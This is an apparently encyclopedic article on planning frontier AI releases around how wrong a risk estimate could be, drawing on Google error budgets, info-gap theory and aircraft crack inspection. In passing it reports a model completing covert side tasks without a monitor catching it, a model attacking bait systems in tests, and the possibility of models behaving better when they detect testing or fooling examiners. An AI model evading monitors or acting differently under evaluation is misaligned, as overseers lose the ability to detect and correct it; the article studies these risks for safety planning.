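# Survivable error budgets as a design target for frontier AI deployment

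## What does it mean to plan a deployment around a survivable error?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Before releasing one, a developer usually estimates how much harm it could do and compares the estimate with a limit. The developer can also plan the release around a survivable error budget, which is how wrong the estimate could be before the harm became too great to bear or impossible to correct. The developer then sizes the release so that an error in the estimate stays within that budget.

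The term "error budget" comes from software operations, where Google's engineers have used such budgets since at least 2015 to decide when an online service may receive new releases. A "survivable error budget", which is not an established standard, covers errors in someone's judgment of a risk rather than failures of a service.

### One release, two questions

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains why the company released Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the capability level it calls "Critical". OpenAI released it because it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This wording follows the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, under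 which it holds back highly capable models until it has sufficiently minimized their risks.

That answers the question "is the estimated risk below the limit?", and OpenAI had evidence for its answer. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI left surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

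*Path to Astra* also describes measures that could help OpenAI notice the problem, stop it and recover if Astra proves far more dangerous in real use than it looked in testing. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorized. A small group of testers gets the advanced hacking capabilities first, with wider access to follow. The general release was also phased, starting on 3 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. But OpenAI gives no figure for how much more dangerous than expected Astra could be before these measures failed to contain the damage.

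The two questions can have different answers. A model might pass every test and still be too risky to release if a single unnoticed flaw would do permanent damage. Misjudging a model with mediocre safeguards may do very little harm if fifty testers use it for a week on the developer's own servers. The first question still matters, because worries about security can stop a release before anyone outside is exposed. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that this happened later the same month, when OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1.

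OpenAI's verdict on Astra is a point estimate of risk, meaning a single best figure or verdict for how likely and how severe harm from a model is. Such a verdict can hide how uncertain it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against what developers and users intend) as "low rather than very low". Anthropic had raised the rating because recent incidents left it less certain, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. The rating therefore combines how large Anthropic thinks the risk is with how unsure it is. The same document gives a best estimate of 161.98 and a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00 for a general index of the model's capabilities, but no interval for the risk rating.

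### The terms of the second question

The error factor, *k*, is the true rate of harm divided by the estimated rate. If a developer expects a model to cause one serious incident a year and the true rate is twenty, *k* is 20.

Whether that is survivable depends heavily on the correction time, *T*, which runs from the start of a harm to the end of exposure and includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, and withdrawing or repairing the model. At twenty incidents a year, a developer should expect fewer than one incident before the exposure ends if its correction time is one week, and about eighteen if it is eleven months. Eleven months is plausible, since The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted that long at a company that takes biological risk seriously.

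A short correction time does nothing about lasting harm, which remains or continues after the developer has withdrawn or repaired the model. If Astra gave a criminal a working attack on a hospital's computers, the criminal could still use it after the developer switched Astra off.

Developers have two main tools for keeping a mistake small. In a staged rollout, they widen access step by step and decide at each step whether to continue, so fewer people are exposed before a problem is discovered. In a rollback, they replace a deployed model or update with an earlier version, which ends the exposure. A release that treats users differently is not necessarily a staged rollout. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everybody, while Mythos is for organizations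 that apply and have a use for its biology or cybersecurity skills. That arrangement could stay the same forever, so it becomes a staged rollout only if Anthropic widens access in steps and is willing to stop at one of them.

A survivable error is a misjudgment of risk whose harm people can bear and which someone can still correct. Both conditions are necessary because the harm from a small mistake keeps adding up if nobody can ever fix it, and a mistake can do terrible harm even if the developer fixes it within an hour.

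A similar idea appears in research on "high-reliability organizations", such as nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a line from that literature saying that the hallmark of such an organization is "not that it is error-free, but that errors don't disable it". But these organizations have had decades of practice with fairly stable technology, while frontier developers replace theirs every few months.

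### How Google's error budget works

Site reliability engineering is Google's name for its way of running large online services. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on the subject, describes the error budget as a routine with four steps:

1. Product managers set a target for the quarter, the service level objective or SLO. It might be that 99.999% of queries succeed.
2. A monitoring system, which belongs to neither side of any argument about releases, measures how the service performs.
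3. The gap between the measured performance and the target is the budget still left for the quarter.
4. While some budget remains, developers may push new releases. When failures have used it up, releases stop for a time and engineers work on making the service more robust.

In Google's example, a service has a quarterly target of 99.999% successful queries, so its error budget is 0.001% of the quarter's queries. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses 20% of that budget. For a service that handles a billion queries a quarter, the budget would be 10,000 failed queries, and the fault would use 2,000 of them, leaving 8,000.

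In the talk *Error Budgets and Risks*, senior Google engineer Alvidrez (2015) explains that complete reliability is almost never the goal, because it competes with everything else people want from a service. Each extra "nine" of reliability costs more than the last, and users soon stop noticing the difference. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. Changes to a service also cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood (2018) in *Example Error Budget Policy*, so a team that insisted on never failing would have to stop improving its product.

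The budget also settles disputes over launches. Google judges its developers largely on how fast they ship and its reliability engineers on how rarely the service breaks, and the two groups used to argue over each launch with no good way to tell who was right. With a shared budget, developers who have nearly run out start asking for more testing themselves, because they don't want to lose their next launch. This works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches, a condition that Google puts in parentheses but that deserves more prominence. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that if an organization has not committed to acting on the budget, the target becomes just another reported figure.

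Thurgood's policy, written for an imaginary mobile game, is an example of such a commitment. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a formal review and fix the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation. However, Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing code during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and lead to a series of broken releases.

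### What changes when the subject is a frontier model

Some writers have already carried error budgets over to AI, and they have mostly kept the counting. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply them to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Their budget is

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*,

where *N* is the number of decisions the agents make. With a 99.9% target and 100,000 decisions, the agents may get 100 of them wrong. Invented facts that lead to actions, breaches of policy and cost overruns all count. As the budget shrinks, the agents get less freedom and humans review more of their work. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" per 1,000 requests, with a different allowance for each use of a model. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

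These tools make sense for a company that runs customer service agents, because the failures are frequent, visible, roughly comparable and mostly reversible. Each of those properties is missing or doubtful for the worst harms from frontier models.

An error budget of 10,000 failed queries gives a team plenty of warning, since it can watch the total climb and slow down. When a harm is so severe that even one instance is too many, the team gets no such warning, because the first instance already exceeds the budget.

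Errors are also harder to observe in a frontier model than in a web server. A server can record each query it fails to answer, and its operators don't have to worry that it will evade the uptime monitor. A frontier model might behave badly in ways that its monitor misses, and people who misuse it will do the damage elsewhere, where the developer can't see it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on LinuxArena, a benchmark in which the model has to complete a covert side task without a monitoring model catching it. It succeeded 22% of the time in one setting and 13.9% in another. The prompts were tuned to bring out the model's best performance, and Anthropic found no long-running deception in actual use.

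Error counts can hide large differences in severity. Google's handbook describes a contacts app in which profile pictures might sometimes fail to load, or one user's private contacts might appear on another user's screen. Both faults might produce the same number of errors, but for the second Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate. Weighting failures by severity helps only up to a point. Under the scheme in *Evaluation Blindness*, six low-severity failures equal one critical failure. That may be tolerable for an office search tool, but no number of clumsy answers equals one successful biological attack.

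Whether an error is survivable also depends on whether it can be reversed. A user whose query fails can usually try again, and Google's error budget resets each quarter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that safety frameworks are especially valuable for harms that could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use of its models, presumably because a good response team helps much less with irreversible ones.

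Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the failures of machine-learning systems cannot be quantified in the way site reliability engineering requires, because the systems are too large and unpredictable and their designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. This looks too strong for everyday failures, since a company can define a wrong decision and count the ones it finds. But the objection is hard to answer for rare and novel harms, so an AI company cannot simply copy Google's error budget.

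A survivable error budget is therefore a ceiling on *k*, the factor by which the judgment of risk may be wrong. A developer would have to work out that ceiling from the correction time, the lasting harm and the amount of harm people can bear. One release might tolerate a risk estimate that is too low by a factor of thirty, and another by a factor of only two. In Google's system a failure uses up part of an allowance, whereas here an incident is mainly evidence that *k* is larger than the developer thought. The developer should then revise its estimate, as Anthropic did in August.

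### A modest version and a strong one

In the modest version, the developer still estimates a model's risk and compares it with a limit. After the model passes, the developer also asks how wrong the estimate could plausibly be and whether an error that large would be survivable. If not, the developer shrinks the release, delays it or finds a way to correct mistakes faster.

This would be a fairly small change to what labs already do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes policies that name dangerous capabilities, test for them and call for stronger safeguards as a model approaches those capabilities. One such policy already contained something like the extra check. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic required a demonstration of "rapid remediation" before deploying certain models, meaning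 that it would find and fix breaches of its safeguards quickly enough to prevent catastrophe. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and even the earlier requirement covered only the speed of repair, not how wrong the underlying estimate could be.

Under the strong version, a developer would ignore its risk estimate and release a model if the model's mistakes were survivable. The argument for this is that the estimate may be too poor to base any decision on. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concedes that numerical limits on risk are difficult to apply reliably because future risks are so complex and uncertain.

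But *k* is a multiple of an estimate, so it has no meaning without that estimate. A supporter of the strong version could drop *k* and ask how much harm the model could do, at the worst rate that seems credible, before anyone stopped it. That still requires an estimate, because somebody has to judge which rates are credible.

The versions also differ in what they permit. The modest version can only block or shrink releases that the estimate would have allowed. The strong version can also approve releases that the estimate would have blocked, such as a week-long trial of a model that its own developer considers dangerous. That may be reasonable if there are few testers and the possible harms are reversible. But if the developer has overlooked one lasting harm, the strong version has removed the other test that might have stopped the release.

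## How would the largest survivable error be calculated?

To work out how large an error would be survivable, a developer has to compare the harm people could bear with the harm it expects before it can withdraw the model. The formula below does this in about the simplest way possible. It is an illustration made for this reference, not an established method, and it has five inputs:

- *h* is the estimated number of serious harms per session, where a session is one conversation or task.
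- *N* is the number of sessions a day.
- *T* is the correction time in days.
- *B* is the bearable harm, meaning the number of serious harms that people could bear from one misjudgment.
- *r* is the number of further harms after withdrawal for each harm before it.

If the estimate is right, the developer should expect *h* × *N* × *T* harms before it withdraws the model, and *r* times as many afterwards. If the true rate is *k* times the estimate, the total is *k* times as large. The largest tolerable *k* is the one that makes this total equal to *B*:

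*k* = *B* / (*h* × *N* × *T* × (1 + *r*))

### An invented release

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its new model to break into company networks. It estimates that one session in 100 million will lead to a break-in. It expects 50 million sessions a day, which means one break-in every two days. Its correction time is four days, so it should expect two break-ins before it withdraws the model. If people could bear 20 break-ins, and none follow after withdrawal, then *k* is 20 divided by 2, or 10. The release is survivable as long as the true rate is no more than ten times the estimate.

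Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the release | Break-ins expected if the estimate is right | Largest tolerable *k* |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 10 |
| Only 5% of users have access | 0.1 | 200 |
| Correction takes 28 days | 14 | about 1.4 |
| Each break-in leads to one more after withdrawal | 4 | 5 |
| Use doubles every day | about 10.8 | about 1.8 |

The last row assumes smooth growth from the same starting point. By the end of the fourth day, use has reached 800 million sessions a day, and the model has handled about 1.08 billion sessions, compared with 200 million with steady use. Those four days expose people to as much risk as nearly 22 days of steady use.

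In the formula, expected harm is proportional to both access and correction time. Limiting access to 5% of users divides the expected harm by 20, and correcting mistakes in about five hours instead of four days has the same effect. Limiting access is usually easier because the developer can decide it in advance, whereas a five-hour correction depends on noticing the problem almost immediately. The figure of 200 holds only if the first users resemble everyone else. If criminals are the most eager to sign up, the rate of harm per session will be higher at the start, and the release will have less room for error than the table indicates.

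A developer can also start by choosing the size of error it wants to survive. To survive an estimate that is thirty times too low, this developer would have to correct mistakes within 32 hours, or limit use to about 17 million sessions a day if correction still takes four days.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The figures in the table are averages, and the actual number of harms will vary by chance. If break-ins happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. At a *k* of 10, the developer should expect 20 break-ins and has about a 44% chance of getting more. For a 95% chance of staying within 20, the expected number must be no higher than about 14, which lowers *k* to about 7.

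This allowance for bad luck matters more when the bearable number is small. If people could bear only five break-ins, the simple formula would give a *k* of 2.5, but the 95% standard would give only 1.3. If they could bear only one, *k* would be 0.5 even under the simple formula, so the release wouldn't be survivable even with a perfectly accurate estimate. Even a *k* of 7 may be too generous, because break-ins probably aren't independent: a criminal who finds a working method will reuse or share it.

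The formula also treats the correction time as fixed, although a harm that happens more often is usually easier to notice. Suppose the developer always notices the problem at the fifth break-in and then needs two days to act. Five break-ins happen before it notices, however wrong the estimate was. The developer should expect *k* more during the next two days, because the estimated rate is one every two days. It could therefore tolerate a *k* of 15 instead of 10. But frequency speeds up detection only if somebody connects the break-ins to the model. Otherwise, correction could take far longer than planned, as it did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards.

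Finally, *k* measures how wrong the harm rate can be if every other input is right. If correction takes eight days instead of four, and each break-in leads to one more, the tolerable *k* falls from 10 to 2.5.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a general version of this calculation called info-gap decision theory. It is meant for decisions where people have estimates but don't know how wrong those estimates might be.

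A more familiar approach is to identify the worst case and reduce its damage. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, accepts this approach where people can identify a meaningful worst case. With new or poorly understood technologies they often can't, and planning for everything the laws of science allow would be uselessly cautious. Info-gap theory instead starts from the outcome people need and measures how wrong their estimates could be before they failed to get it. i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019) describes this as securing necessary outcomes "over the widest range of surprise".

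Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, explains the method, which has four steps:

1. The analyst starts with a best estimate, *ũ*, of the uncertain quantity *u*.
2. Around the estimate, the analyst draws a series of larger and larger sets of possible values. The size of a set is *α*, the "horizon of uncertainty". At *α* = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and it usually grows without limit. The analyst doesn't assign probabilities to the values inside.
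3. The analyst states the worst acceptable result, *R*<sub>c</sub>.
4. For each possible decision *d*, the analyst finds the largest *α* at which every value in the set still gives an acceptable result. That is the robustness of the decision, and the analyst prefers the decision with the most.

If *U*(*α*, *ũ*) is the set of size *α* and *R*(*d*, *u*) is the result of the decision, the robustness is

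*α̂*(*d*) = max { *α* ≥ 0 : *R*(*d*, *u*) ≥ *R*<sub>c</sub> for every *u* in *U*(*α*, *ũ*) }.

In the invented release, *u* is the true rate of break-ins and *ũ* is the estimate of one in 100 million sessions. Each set contains every rate within a factor of 1 + *α* of the estimate, above or below. The requirement is no more than 20 expected break-ins, so the robustness is 9 and *k* is 10. The formula for *k* is therefore a simple info-gap calculation.

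The general theory can also handle several uncertain inputs at once. If the developer allows the harm rate and the correction time to be wrong by the same factor, the largest tolerable factor is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If the number of sessions might be wrong by that factor too, the limit falls to about 2.2, far below 10, even though the release itself hasn't changed.

Both robustness and the best choice depend on what people are willing to accept. Ben-Haim discusses "innovation dilemmas", in which a new technology looks better than the old one but is much more uncertain. Suppose an old model causes six harms a month, and its developer predicts that a replacement will cause two. The old figure comes from long experience, so the developer treats a 10% error in it as equivalent to a 100% error in the prediction.

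If people could bear only five harms a month, the old model would already be unacceptable, and the new one would be the only candidate. If they could bear ten, the old model would be the more robust choice. Its true rate would have to be 67% higher than the estimate to reach that limit, which is nearly seven steps of 10%, while the new model would reach it after four steps of 100%. A developer that looked only at the predictions would pick the new model in both cases. But the ten-to-one ratio between the errors is a guess, and a different ratio could make the new model the more robust choice at a limit of ten.

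Ben-Haim says that in many situations greater robustness means a better chance of success. This is clearly true when a developer compares two ways of releasing the same model, because a release with a *k* of 10 survives every error that a release with a *k* of 5 would survive, and some larger ones. This reasoning fails for two different models, because their estimates may not be equally good. A *k* of 20 for a model that hardly anyone has tested may be worse than a *k* of 5 for a model that people have studied for a year.

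### Does the calculation depend on a worthless estimate?

In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, calls it "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty, where the estimate is poor, the range of possible values is vast and nobody knows which values are likely. The calculation starts at the estimate and works outward until it reaches the first unacceptable value, so values further away don't affect the result. If the estimate is a wild guess, the true value could easily be one of those.

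Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, illustrates this with two decisions. The first gives acceptable results in a small region around the estimate and fails almost everywhere else. The second gives acceptable results almost everywhere but fails at a point close to the estimate. Info-gap theory ranks the first higher, which looks wrong if nobody has reason to trust the estimate. Sniedovich says that engineers have used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", since about 1960, but for small disturbances around a known value.

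Part of this objection doesn't apply to the simple formula for *k*. The expected number of break-ins always rises with the true rate, so a single threshold separates acceptable rates below it from unacceptable rates above it. That threshold is *B* / (*N* × *T* × (1 + *r*)), or one break-in per 10 million sessions in the invented case. It doesn't depend on the estimate *h*, so the developer would still have the right threshold even if *h* were badly wrong.

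But *k* does depend on *h*. If the developer had estimated one break-in per billion sessions, *k* would have been 100, even though the release would have been just as dangerous. A developer can get a comfortable *k* by being optimistic about the risk. It would therefore be sensible to publish the threshold alongside *k*, so that outsiders can compare it with their own estimates.

The objection is stronger when a model can cause several kinds of harm. The calculation covers only the quantities somebody thought to include, so a large *k* for break-ins does not justify confidence about a kind of misuse the developer never considered.

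Ben-Haim replied to Sniedovich in the same journal issue, arguing that the sets around the estimate keep expanding, so whether the result is "local" depends on how large the robustness turns out to be. The analyst can be confident only near the estimate if the robustness is small, but over a wide range of errors if it is large. Ben-Haim also denies that the method assumes the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate could be.

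This is a fair reply, but it works only if somebody can tell what counts as large. Ben-Haim leaves that to the analyst and describes "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgment, but it is also partly a factual question. A *k* of 10 is large if a developer's past estimates were usually within a factor of two, and small if some were off by a factor of a hundred. Info-gap theory can't settle this because it excludes likelihoods by design. The developer needs evidence from outside the calculation, most obviously a record of how far its earlier estimates were from the truth.

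The two also disagree about whether info-gap theory is new. Sniedovich argues that it is a special case of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which favors the option with the best worst outcome. Ben-Haim answers that the two methods can recommend different decisions, because someone who needs a minimum result may choose differently from someone who wants the best result in an assumed worst case. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) partly supports Sniedovich on the mathematics, showing that under fairly mild conditions info-gap solutions coincide with those of a related worst-case rule if the analyst varies the assumed amount of uncertainty.

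Sniedovich (2022) was still making both complaints a decade later in *Review 2-2022*. The complaint about novelty matters little for a release decision, because *k* is the same whatever the method is called, but the complaint about poor estimates matters a great deal.

### How aircraft engineers plan for missed cracks

Aircraft engineers have a practical answer to a similar problem. A hidden crack can destroy an aircraft, and any inspection can miss one.

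The US Air Force once relied on "safe life" design, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace it before then. AFGROW's *Introduction* to the Air Force handbook on damage tolerance explains that this approach did not protect aircraft whose parts couldn't tolerate defects from manufacturing or use. In the early 1970s the Air Force began to assume that even new airframes might contain damage. In a review of Air Force structural failures, Lincoln attributes the change to the F-111.

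The US Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) describes the current procedure. Engineers assume that a part already has a crack in the worst possible place and direction. They calculate how long the crack would take to reach its critical size, at which the part could fail, and schedule the first inspection at half that time. If the inspectors find nothing, the engineers still assume that the part has a crack, just too small for the inspection method to find reliably. They calculate the growth again from that size and schedule the next inspection after half of the new growth time.

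Suppose an inspection reliably finds cracks of 2 millimeters or more, the part could fail at 20 millimeters, and a crack takes 6,000 flight hours to grow between those sizes. Inspectors would then check the part every 3,000 hours. If cracks grew almost twice as fast as calculated, they would still find the crack before the part failed. The rule therefore tolerates an error factor of about 2 in the speed of crack growth.

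According to AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, the structure has to last longer than the planned inspection interval to cover uncertainties that analysis and laboratory tests might miss.

American civil aviation uses similar margins. For parts that don't suit damage-tolerant design, such as landing gear, engineers can still set a safe life. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) starts with a "scatter factor" of 3 for those parts. Before any adjustments, a part that lasted 30,000 flights in a test could stay in service for 10,000. To use this factor, manufacturers must understand how similar parts fail, control the quality of their materials and production, and test a part that represents the real one. Otherwise, they must justify a factor of at least 3.

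Aircraft engineers can use factors of 2 and 3, which are smaller than the *k* of 10 in the invented release, because they have good measurements. A developer with worse measurements would need a larger factor.

### What AI lacks for the same calculation

An AI developer that copied this procedure would treat a passed safety test as an inspection that found no cracks. It would assume that the model has the most dangerous flaw the test could have missed, estimate how soon that flaw could cause unbearable harm, and plan to test again well before then. The developer would have trouble estimating nearly every quantity in this calculation.

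The Air Force has figures for the size of crack that each inspection method can reliably find. AI developers have no similar figures for dangerous capabilities or hidden misbehavior. Anthropic's LinuxArena results are a start because they measure how often a model completed a covert task without a monitor catching it. But they cover one type of behavior in a few settings, and a developer can't easily use them to estimate the worst flaw its tests would miss.

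The calculation also depends on cracks growing slowly and steadily, and harm from AI might not grow that way. A trick for getting around a model's safeguards can spread from one person to the general public in a day. That is closer to the doubling in the invented release than to the growth of a crack that takes thousands of flight hours to become dangerous.

Another difficulty is that people change how they use a model as they learn. The FAA expects engineers to base their calculations on measured loads from sources such as turbulence, landings and cabin pressure. A developer can measure how people use its model today, but criminals will look for weak points and change their methods when they find one. Ben-Haim argues that predictions of human behavior are generally likely to go wrong because people act on what they know, and nobody can know in advance what they will discover.

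Even aircraft engineers have trouble when an aircraft's use changes. Lincoln describes a T-38 training jet that failed after the training command dramatically changed how it flew its jets without telling the maintenance engineers, who kept the old inspection intervals. The Air Force now tracks how each aircraft flies and adjusts its inspections accordingly. An AI developer could similarly recalculate *k* whenever use grows quickly or customers start giving the model a new kind of work.

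Engineers can also measure how much damage a structure can take by cutting into a test article and loading it, but nobody can run such a test on a society to find out how many AI-assisted break-ins it can bear. *B* is therefore partly a political choice, and the people who would suffer the harm may choose a lower number than the developer would.

The FAA requires aircraft manufacturers to set a limit on total service life and to show through full-scale testing that "widespread fatigue damage" is unlikely before then. In this kind of damage, many small cracks develop across similar parts of an aircraft. The cracks may be too small to find at first, but together they can weaken the whole structure, so the FAA does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone. Frontier models have a comparable weakness because every copy of a model shares the same flaws.

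Until the manufacturer finishes that testing, no aircraft of the type may fly more than half as many cycles as the test article has completed. Such a rule would be very demanding for AI, because the developer in the hypothetical release would need 100 million realistic test sessions for each day of ordinary use.

Aircraft engineers still don't foresee everything. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports that in 2017 a crew chief found a large crack in a T-38, in a place that neither full-scale tests nor computer models had predicted. But the Air Force was able to ground all its T-38s while it looked for more cracks, and it inspected them within four days.

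For common and visible harms, such as a model sometimes deleting customers' files, a developer could probably collect enough data for a useful calculation. For rare and severe harms, it would have to guess most of the inputs. The formula could still show which guesses affect the answer most, but the answer would be no more reliable than the guesses.

### When the evaluator is too optimistic

Some errors in an estimate are random, and a developer can reduce those by testing more. Others come from an evaluator that consistently makes a model look better than it is, and more tests with the same evaluator don't reduce them.

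In November, Lonkar (2026) simulated this problem in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, which studies agents that change their own prompts, memories or tools. Such an agent needs an evaluator to score its performance with and without each update, and a rule for deciding which updates to keep. Lonkar compared a rule that uses the evaluator's scores unadjusted with a "calibrated" rule that allows for the evaluator's tendency to overrate updates.

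Each simulated campaign had ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. A beneficial update improved the agent's true score by 0.25, and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent could keep an update only if its measured improvement was at least 0.05 after an allowance for sampling error. Lonkar made the evaluator overrate updates by 0, 0.10 or 0.25, varied the amount of testing, and ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination.

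When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, a harmful update looked like an improvement of 0.15. The face-value rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. By chance, about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful updates, so the rule probably failed in every campaign that contained one. Lonkar then increased the number of observations per update from 5,000 to 80,000, and the result was still 2,997.

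At an optimism of 0.10, the same rule accepted no harmful updates, because each one appeared to have no effect. The rule could tolerate an error of 0.15, the distance between a harmful update's true effect and the threshold for keeping it. This is a simple case of a survivable error, and an optimism of 0.25 was well above it.

The calibrated rule uses a second sample to compare the evaluator with a more trusted procedure, such as human judges who don't know which version they are scoring. It then subtracts a cautious estimate of the evaluator's optimism. Under this rule, the agent accepted no harmful updates in any of the 3,000 campaigns, whatever the evaluator's optimism. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it kept only 52.6% to 76.2% of the beneficial updates, depending on the optimism, but with 20,000 it kept all of them.

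But calibration helps only if the calibration sample resembles the real test. In another run, Lonkar set the evaluator's optimism at 0.05 in the calibration sample and 0.25 in the real test, and made all ten updates harmful. The calibrated rule accepted at least one harmful update in each of the 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 observations in each sample. A frontier developer could create the same mismatch by checking its evaluator on ordinary requests and then relying on it to judge attacks by skilled criminals. The mismatch could also arise if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

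Good calibration also takes a lot of data. Lonkar calculates that for an update whose true effect is 0.10 better than the threshold, 84,564 observations per measure would be enough if it is the first one proposed, and 231,929 if it is the hundredth. The number rises because the rule has to keep the total chance of a false acceptance below 5%, however many updates the agent proposes.

The simulation used no real agents, and Lonkar chose effects that were easy to tell apart, so the failure rates don't predict how often real systems would go wrong. The simulation also measured average performance, not the rate of a rare harm. Lonkar warns that an average score can hide a rare catastrophe and recommends separate limits for such events.

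Those limits would still need data. In the invented release, a sample of 100,000 sessions would contain 0.001 break-ins on average at the estimated rate and 0.01 at ten times that rate. The developer would almost certainly see none in either case, so it couldn't tell from the sample whether its estimate was right or ten times too low.

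## Why not simply improve the estimate of risk?

A developer that can't tell a good risk estimate from one that is ten times too low could try to improve its estimates. Labs, governments and researchers already put a lot of work into this. It helps with some questions, because people soon find out how wrong an estimate was, but for the most severe harms they may not find out for decades.

### Four ways to judge a model's risk

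The most direct way to estimate risk is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. Their median answer was 0.3%, which amounts to at least 300 expected deaths a year. Anyone who relies on this estimate needs a reason to trust both the probability and the severity. A developer also needs to know how much its own model changes the probability.

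Most labs instead use capability thresholds, adding safeguards when tests find a dangerous ability. This avoids quantifying harm, but it works only if the tests find everything the model can do and the chosen abilities are the ones that lead to harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk.

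Thresholds also become less useful once a model passes nearly every test. Anthropic's policy has put less weight on them since February 2026, according to *Section 2* of hugobowne's online summary of the company's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview. That model had reached the top of many tests, so Anthropic relied partly on judgment to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low.

Expert forecasts can cover questions that no test can answer. They deserve trust if the same experts, or experts chosen the same way, have a good record on similar questions.

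A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers traditionally build the case from a system's design through to its retirement. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly begin when the model is finished, and rest on the developer having tested it and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test their engines too, but their safety cases also cover their design decisions.

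Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of such an argument. Anthropic argues that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that its assessment found none, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. The assessment is weak evidence without the last claim, because a model able to fool its examiners would have produced the same result.

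### Forecasts of what AI can do

The experts in the biorisk study also predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Most of them expected this after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most of the experts had predicted.

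A year later, a different panel had a similar experience with a much shorter forecast. METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In April and May 2026, experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four-fifths of the growth the experts expected in eight months had arrived in 18 days, so their forecast could be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

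*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems. The median answer was 60%, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. The survey came out on 10 November 2025, and on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof of one of the other six, the Riemann hypothesis, found together with Anthropic's Claude. Two organizations that specialize in computer-checked proofs endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the period, they would have given the first year only about a 4% chance, though one success can't refute a 60% forecast.

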